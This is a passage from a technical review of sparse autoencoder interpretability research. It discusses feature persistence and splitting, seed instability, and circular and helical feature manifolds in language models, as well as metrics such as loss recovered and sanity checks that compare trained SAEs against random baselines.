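If the principle holds for real models, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Such a model converts a whole text into one vector, typically for search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, raising the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. Two latents counted as a match if their feature directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could match only one other.

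| Latents | Gemini: match in an SAE with another random seed | Gemini: match in every larger SAE | Nemotron: match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-latent SAEs persisted in all five larger SAEs. When the researchers compared latents by the texts on which they were active rather than by their directions, the figures were 60 percent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron. In SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, more common features were much more likely to persist, as the principle predicts.

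For the second test, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one with Wikipedia material and one without. Between 26 and 59 percent of the features matched across collections. For principal component analysis (PCA), the share was at most 15 percent, with a median of 1 percent. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because when several components explain similar amounts of variance, a slight change in the data can rotate them into one another. Most of those components would then fail to match even if the two collections were very similar.

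These results are good evidence that SAEs find some structure that doesn't depend on dictionary size or training texts. They don't show that the shared directions are atoms, because many theories would predict some overlap. Also, an embedding summarizes a whole text and is trained for comparing texts, whereas most interpretability research studies the middle layers of models that generate text one token at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

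### Splitting and absorption

In a larger SAE, several specific latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related failure called absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some inputs it should cover. As Paulo and Belrose recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a latent for "lion" already represents the first letter. Both findings seem to contradict the idea that larger SAEs keep the common features and add rarer ones.

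Peng and colleagues respond that the learned directions are often "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. Suppose there are atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every text about either animal activates "pet" as well. What the SAE learns depends on how many latents it can spend on the three:

| Latents available | Learned directions | Latent active for both animals? | Active latents per text |
|---|---|---|---|
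| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | yes | 1 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | no | 1 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | yes | 2 |

The general feature disappears at two latents and returns at three. The last column suggests a second cause of splitting. If an SAE has plenty of latents but a tight limit on how many can be active, training may still favor the middle solution, because it needs only one active latent per text.

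The Gemini SAEs contain a real case. The table shows the share of words that activate the "starts with a" latent, grouped by their first two letters.

| Latents in the SAE | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each with some of the "a" direction mixed in. Across word prefixes, places and biological species, latents in the two largest sizes detected both general and specific categories best on average.

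However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every size, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This result supports the molecule explanation, but it weakens the claim that general features return because the dictionary is larger.

The theory deals with absorption partly by assumption. A separate theorem covers families in which a child feature such as "dog" is active only together with its parent, "pet". In that case we can rewrite the sum as

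z_pet·a_pet + z_dog·a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog)·a_pet + z_dog·(a_dog − λa_pet)

for any number λ. With λ = −1, the "dog" direction includes "pet", and the coefficient of "pet" falls to zero whenever the two values are equal, which is absorption. The theorem excludes this code by assuming that the dog value is sometimes larger than the pet value, since the coefficient of "pet" would then be negative. If the values of parent and child always rise and fall together, the theorem gives no protection.

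Positive values of λ remain possible, so the theorem guarantees only that the right latents are active on the right texts. The direction learned for "dog" could be "dog" minus some amount of "pet", and steering with it would make the text less about pets.

Leask and colleagues argue that SAE latents are not canonical units of analysis. According to Paulo and Belrose, a second SAE trained to decompose the feature directions of the first can break latents into more specific parts. This is compatible with the atomic theory if the first SAE learned molecules. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE is active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues could write most of its direction as a sum of separate latents from the 131,072-latent SAE. But those latents are only proxies for atoms, because a still larger dictionary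 might split them too, and the theory gives no way to tell when latents can't be split further.

### Choosing the wrong sparsity

The recovery principle assumes that the SAE allows exactly as many active features as the model uses. Peng and colleagues cite Chanin and co-workers, who found that the wrong number makes the learned directions correlate with one another, and who suggest choosing the number that brings them closest to perpendicular.

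The same mechanism could explain the clusters of similar latents in large SAEs. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that these latents all contain a San Francisco atom, which the SAE couldn't represent separately because the sparsity penalty was too strong. In their own SAEs, the directions for prefixes starting with "a" had a median cosine of 0.14 with 32,768 latents and 0.01 with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many active latents, so the drop could be due to its size, the extra active latents, or both.

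Perpendicular directions are a risky target, though. Prieto and colleagues found that networks can give related features similar directions because the interference is useful, and in such a network the most perpendicular dictionary would be wrong. Allowing more active latents doesn't always make features more stable, either. Raising the number from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE lowered the share of persistent features from 73 to 59 percent. In simulations where the true number was eight, moderate errors in this setting did limited harm, but setting it far too low made the activation patterns much less consistent across dictionary sizes.

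### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise average similarity, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent were shared. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

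When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features, so the absence of a latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

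Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, because the fraction of shared latents falls with dictionary size. In the Gemini results, this fraction also falls, from 92 to 55 percent, but the number of shared latents rises from 470 to nearly 18,000. The recovery principle predicts this if a larger SAE finds more of the common atoms and fills the rest of its dictionary in ways that depend on the seed.

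In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. They matched latents using only decoder vectors, so their criterion is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's.

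Stable latents were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39 percent of cases, against 11 percent for stable ones. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. These results agree with the recovery principle, since the unstable latents are mostly rare and matter little individually.

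The geometry of the unstable latents is harder to reconcile with the theory. The unstable latents of one SAE span roughly the same region of activation space as those of another, and this region has fewer effective dimensions than the one spanned by stable latents. The SAEs seem to learn different directions within the same region. For example, if activations fill a plane evenly, any two perpendicular directions describe them equally well, and the pair an SAE learns depends on its seed. A curved feature could have a similar effect. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in artificial data by confining true features to a low-dimensional region. When many features lie in a few dimensions, small groups of them become linearly dependent, which violates the atomic postulate. The postulate may therefore hold for only part of an activation.

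The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Yet even at 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE's did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has settled on its final features.

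Some reported instability may thus come from insufficient training, but that can't explain all of it, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens. They also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. The recovery principle doesn't explain this difference, because it applies to any SAE with a low enough loss, however it selects its active latents.

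### Unstable sets of active features

Even when individual latents are reproducible, the set of active latents can behave unexpectedly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If latents stand for independent properties, the adjective should add some latents at the word "shovel" and remove few or none. In artificial data with 70 known features, wide enough SAEs came close to this. In Gemma 3 270M and other models, adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on the noun, and the losses grew with the number of adjectives. The researchers avoided SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, because these have to drop some latents whenever others become active.

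Absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" latent replaces a "shovel" latent, doesn't seem to explain the losses. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, but they lost latents at similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also judge that interference from the adjective is too small to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had readings close to their thresholds at the noun when they switched off, so the adjective had not strongly suppressed them.

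The atomic theory doesn't explain this result but is compatible with it. The postulate describes how features combine into an activation, but not which features a model computes for a given text. After "yellow", a model might represent the noun differently, for example because it predicts different words to follow. To distinguish a real change in the model from an SAE error, researchers would need to know the true features, as they do in artificial data.

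*Priors in Time* objected that SAE training treats neighbouring tokens as independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* makes the same objection for image models, which divide a picture into patches and compute an activation for each. Shuffling the patches leaves an ordinary SAE's loss unchanged, so the loss does not favour a latent that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it. Latents are often inactive on some patches inside the object they seem to detect. The paper proposes splitting each patch's code into a smooth part, with a penalty for differences between neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects.

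This change improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings, though the artificial data favoured the method because they had the same smooth and local parts it assumes. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the latents matched human-labelled regions better, but the reconstructions lost some fine detail. The recovery principle applies to each activation separately, so it gives no reason to expect that information about neighbours should help. The two may be compatible because the principle describes SAEs with nearly optimal loss and the right sparsity. If real SAEs fall short, several dictionaries may fit the activations about equally well, and assumptions about neighbouring patches can then determine which one the SAE learns.

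## Are features single straight directions?

Language models seem to store some quantities, mainly dates, numbers and positions, in planes or on curves rather than along single directions. This makes interpreting an SAE's latents one at a time much less reliable. It could also explain some of the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds.

### Features that cannot be split

We can always pair two unrelated features and call the result two-dimensional. To exclude such cases, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined irreducible features. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits in either of these ways:

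- The parts are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts never occur together. Their example is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction.

A circle is irreducible. The point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. These are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. They are also not mutually exclusive, because both are non-zero at most angles. The same is true for any rotation of the axes, because rotating a circle about its center leaves it unchanged.

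Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so the paper uses two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points within a thin band around any straight line. A low mixture index is evidence against a split into parts that never occur together.

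Engels and colleagues sorted the directions of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity to find candidates. They reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and scored the resulting points. The clusters for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In each, the points lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

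For the days-of-the-week cluster in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. By their formula, an evenly filled circle has a mixture index of about 0.22, so the cluster is well short of the ideal. Typical clusters did worse on both scores. The scores depend only on statistics, not on how the model uses the feature. Few other clusters were interpretable, either because such features are rare or because the method misses them.

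### Do models calculate with the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

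To test whether the two larger models use their circles, the researchers fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle. They moved the activation to the point for another day and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle intervention usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components. But that comparison favours the circle, because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day.

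A better test used the plane from the SAE cluster at layer 8 of Mistral. After the swap, the new answer outscored the original by 2.0 on average, compared with 2.6 for the plane fitted to the task. At layer 6, the same SAE plane still gave a margin of 2.3, while the same fitted plane had no effect. The SAE plane was apparently more stable across layers than the plane fitted to one layer. Placing the activation at other points in the plane showed that the answer depends mainly on the angle. Mistral also places "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

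### Numbers on a helix

Arithmetic needs both a number's size and its digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with six to eight billion parameters represent the numbers from 0 to 99 approximately as

h(a) = c·a + Σ_T [u_T cos(2πa/T) + v_T sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where c, u_T and v_T are fixed vectors. The first term is a straight line, and each period T adds a circle. A line plus one circle makes a helix, and they call the full version a generalized helix. The period-10 circle records the last digit, and the period-2 term records whether the number is odd or even.

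On such a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Adding the two vectors would not add their angles. Adding the angles requires products such as cos a · cos b, which need a non-linear step. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.

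To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and inserted an approximation of the activation for the right one. The table shows how much each approximation raised the correct answer's score at the layer where it worked best.

| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
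| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Is a odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix and the polynomial also have nine terms each, so the comparison is fair. For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of what the model uses. It does worse than principal components on three tasks, including the trivial equation in the last row, so the models' representation of numbers must contain something besides the helix.

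### Counting characters along a curve

The clearest case of a curve that looks like a straight direction is in Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. A single linear readout still recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, which is why the curve can look like one direction.

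One test prompt ended 42 characters into a line, with too little room left for the next word, "aluminum." Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another character count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions, the first of which is resolution. Placing 150 distinguishable values along one line would require some very long vectors, while giving each value its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions needs shorter vectors than the line and fewer dimensions than the separate directions. As a side effect, the curve ripples, so the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then rises again.

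The second is that the model needs to compare the count with the line width. If both lay on straight lines, their inner product would grow with either number instead of peaking where they match. With curves, an attention head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product then peaks just before the end of the line. In the residual stream, the cosine between a count and its best-matching width is at most about 0.25. After the head applies its query and key matrices, it is close to 1.

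### What a curve makes readable

Researchers often call such curves and surfaces feature manifolds. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a general theory of them in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999. If each value has its own direction, and the direction changes continuously with the value, the representation has the same topology as the feature. Years then form a curve with two ends, and days of the year form a loop.

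The shape of the curve determines which functions of a variable a later layer can compute with a single inner product. Let z run from 0 to 1. If z is represented along a straight line, every inner product changes linearly with z, so none can peak in the middle. If z is represented as (z, z²), the inner product with (1, −1) is z − z², which peaks at z = 1/2. Curves that bend through more dimensions allow more such functions, for example one peaking in each decade when the variable is a year.

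Their main theorem relates the distance between values to length along the curve of their representations. Suppose that when two values are a small distance r apart, the cosine between their unit-length representations is about 1 − cr² for some constant c. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the representations are about r√(2c) apart. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance between values. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points on the curve need not be proportional to it, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

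For GPT-2's representations of years, the order of the points along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with chronological order. Modell and colleagues also plotted Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the apparently flat circles weave up and down in the third dimension.

### What a sparse autoencoder does to a circle

Suppose an SAE represents points on a circle using N evenly spaced directions, with only one latent active for each point. Each latent then covers one arc, and the share of variance left unexplained is about 18 percent with 4 latents, 5 percent with 8, and 0.6 percent with 24.

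Three directions 120 degrees apart (the Mercedes-Benz frame) are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, with at most two latents active per point. But an L1 penalty discourages this solution. Halfway between two of these directions, both coefficients are 1, so the penalty is twice what it is on a direction itself. With 24 evenly spaced directions, the coefficients never add up to more than about 1.01. An SAE can therefore keep lowering its loss by adding directions that divide the circle into smaller arcs, even though they reveal no new structure.

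In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and got this result, with the loss still falling after dozens of latents. They worry that common curved features could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when the points' distance from the origin also varied, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. The cones in GPT-2 have this kind of variation, so the problem may be mild in practice, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

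Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold. In shattering, separate latents cover separate pieces. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active, and no small group is sufficient. They trained five types of SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. When the concept was calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that responded to the decade.

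A label for a single latent can therefore be accurate and still miss the feature. Steering with a single latent is also unreliable. If the days of the week form a regular heptagon, adding the Thursday direction to a Monday activation gives a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at less than half the original length. To reach Thursday, we also have to subtract the Monday direction.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since many sets of arcs cover a curve equally well. The line-break study found more consistency between dictionaries. Ten features covered the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and dictionaries of different sizes contained similar families. One possible reason is that we can rotate the arcs on a circle freely, while a curve with two ends leaves less choice about where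 to place them.

### Which linearity claims fail?

As explained earlier, a circle in a plane contradicts only the claim that each feature has one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose replacing the sum of directions with a sum of subspaces:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, and the columns of Vᵢ are the axes of that feature's subspace. Doubling the intensity still doubles the vector, as the cone shape requires. A single inner product can pick out one day if intensities are similar. For example, if the days form a regular heptagon with points at distance 1 from the origin, the readout for Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day. But a Tuesday of twice the strength would give 1.25, more than Wednesday itself.

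The "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks, where length marks position, are a greater challenge. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe them as non-linear features that no linear subspace contains. A simplified version of such a code stores a list of two letters by adding the first letter's vector at full length and the second's at a tenth of the length. An inner product that reads the amount of A then gives:

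| List | Reading for A | Is A second? |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | 0 | no |
| B, A | 0.1 | yes |
| A, B | 1 | no |
| A, A | 1.1 | yes |

No threshold separates the "yes" rows from the "no" rows. The contributions still add, but "A is first" and "A is second" have parallel vectors, so linear access fails. An SAE would probably learn one latent for A, and its label would leave out the order. The rescaling before each transformer layer doesn't rule out such codes, because it preserves the ratio between the two lengths. But the evidence for such codes comes from recurrent networks in a synthetic setting, so it doesn't show that large language models use them.

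Neither kind of code is evidence against addition itself. Bolik and colleagues found a loss of latents when they added adjectives. This result is more directly relevant to addition, but it has other possible explanations.

### The error that remains

If models used many features that SAEs can't represent, those features might leave traces in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call this error dark matter, and they tested how much of it a linear map can predict from the original activation h. An SAE that lacks feature i leaves zᵢaᵢ in the error. If a readout bᵢ recovers the feature's value, this term equals (bᵢ·h)aᵢ, which is a linear function of h. A linear map should therefore be able to predict the error that missing linear features produce.

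Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, linear maps explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the SAE at the same sparsity reduced the linear part of the error but left the non-linear part roughly constant. If this trend continues, widening the SAE alone will not remove the non-linear part.

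New SAEs trained separately on the two parts did somewhat better on the linear part. They left 54 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the non-linear part, and their latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the non-linear part is not just noise with no effect on the output. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the non-linear part.

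An SAE can produce non-linear error even from a perfectly flat circle, so this error is not a reliable measure of the model's non-linear features. With eight directions and one active latent per point, a linear map can predict only 5 percent of the error, because the error changes direction several times around the circle. Adding latents shrinks this kind of error but did not shrink the measured non-linear error, so circles can explain only part of it.

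Part of an activation may also be dense, with many directions in use on almost every token. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small channel to SAEs that has no sparsity constraint. This would fit the finding in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) that very frequently active latents tend to reflect meaningful parts of the model's representation.

### Dictionaries of subspaces and curves

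One way to repair SAEs would be to learn a subspace Vᵢ for each feature and penalise the length of fᵢ as a whole. Every point on a circle would then get the same penalty, so splitting the circle into arcs would not reduce it. The designer would have to choose the number of dimensions for each feature or find a way to learn it. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis proposed another design, the bilinear autoencoder, to find manifolds. But Bhalla and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the best option for now was to group the latents of ordinary SAEs after training, which they call a workaround.

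Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, but latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so their similarity is negative. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model to the pattern of active and inactive latents. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. A group of latents with strong couplings, positive or negative, is a candidate manifold.

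In a test with nine latents from three known manifolds, these couplings clearly separated the groups, while cosine similarity did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unfamiliar one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, strong negative couplings are ambiguous evidence of a manifold, since latents for two languages may also exclude each other without lying on a common curve.

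If labels are available, we can look for a curve without an SAE. An ordinary probe for release dates tries to predict the year. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced, also learns which functions of the year to predict. It finds the function f₁ and readout w₁ that minimise the average of

(f₁(year) − w₁·h − b₁)²

where f₁ must have mean zero and variance one, so that it can't shrink to nothing. It then repeats the search for functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Finally, a regression of the activations on each fₖ gives a feature direction uₖ, and the curve is u₁f₁(year) + u₂f₂(year) + … The method thus keeps readout directions and feature directions separate.

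Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Some of the learned functions were easier to predict than the year itself, and after a rotation the first five roughly separated the decades. Adding vectors that follow the time curve changed the release years the model gave. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the learned functions picked out individual states.

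The theory behind the probe assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation. If the older works in such a dataset were more often books, the curve would pick up that correlation, just as steering vectors pick up correlations in the data used to build them.

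## Do the recovered features describe what the model computes?

A dictionary can describe activations well and still miss what the model does with them. Suppose an activation is (3, 5) and the later layers read only the first coordinate. A dictionary that captures only the second coordinate accounts for 25/34, or 74 percent, of the activation's squared length, but it misses everything the later layers use. Similarly, a latent can have a clear meaning even if the model doesn't use the property it detects.

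Researchers therefore also judge dictionaries by how they affect the model's output and how useful they are in practical tasks. The results depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

### Running the model on reconstructions

One test replaces the activation at some layer with its reconstruction and lets the model continue. The model's loss, which is lower the more probability it gives to the actual next tokens, then rises from L_model to L_SAE. Papers often turn this rise into a percentage called loss recovered:

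loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_zero is the loss after setting the activation to zero, a baseline that makes almost any reconstruction look good. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, Bushnaq prefers the other measure that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, which is the compute needed to train a model whose normal loss is L_SAE.

The table compares the two measures for a model whose loss rises from 2 to 13 after zeroing. Its figures use the illustrative assumption that each tenfold cut in training compute raises the loss by 12 percent.

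| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 98% | 1/10 |
| 2.51 | 95% | 1/100 |
| 3.00 | 91% | about 1/3,800 |

The first row is close to the actual result for GPT-4. Bushnaq guesses that most SAEs preserve between 1 and 10 percent of the original compute. Studying circuits means inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

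The raw increase in loss can also be misleading, because equal increases can correspond to very different reductions in compute. Under the same assumption, a rise from 4.5 to 5 corresponds to reducing compute by a factor of about 9, while a rise from 1.5 to 2 corresponds to a factor of about 350.

Equivalent compute is also an imperfect measure, because fitting the right scaling curve for a model is difficult and the result doesn't show which abilities suffer. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) addresses the gap by adapting the model to the SAE, so the dictionary describes a slightly different model from the original.

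### Networks that have learned nothing

An interpretability score is informative only if uninterpretable features score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to predict whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

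For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

The overlap is less strange than it sounds, because text is already sparse before any network processes it. If the token embeddings are sparse sums, h = Az, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives

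Wh = (WA)z

which has the same sparse code in a different dictionary. An SAE can therefore find real properties of the text in a network that has learned nothing. In toy experiments, random MLPs even seemed to make their inputs sparser. So a well-described latent in a trained model may reflect the text and not anything the model learned to compute.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. They also mention two earlier comparisons that favoured trained models. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by their interpretability scores, and a 2024 study of chess models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. Heap and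 colleagues' 2025 result therefore casts doubt on average interpretability scores, but it doesn't settle how much SAEs find in trained models.

### Dictionaries that have learned little

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations, each made from about 20 of 3,200 known features, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common features.

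This is strong evidence that good reconstruction can coexist with wrong features, but the test may be harder than the real problem. Compressed sensing estimates that finding k active features among m takes on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions. For the test's 20 active features among 3,200, that is about 101 dimensions, and the data had 100. If Gemma 2 2B had as many features as the paper's SAEs have latents (73,728, with 160 active), the estimate would be about 980 dimensions, and the model has 2,304.

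In the second experiment, they trained SAEs on Gemma with some parts held at or near their random starting values. Freezing the decoder keeps the feature directions random, and freezing the encoder keeps the readout directions random. In the soft-frozen version, each feature direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12.

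| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent as a classifier | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen baselines match trained SAEs. This is too strong, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever frozen baseline did best on each measure. Across all their models and layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

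The editing score should also be compared with 0.5, the score for an edit that changes nothing. The test replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success on the fact that should change and stability of the facts that should not, so an edit that changes nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The trained SAE's 0.72 is 0.22 above this baseline, while the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only 0.05 above it. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test hardly measured anything there.

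The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on editing, but it is not really random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, so it can partly align with a true feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

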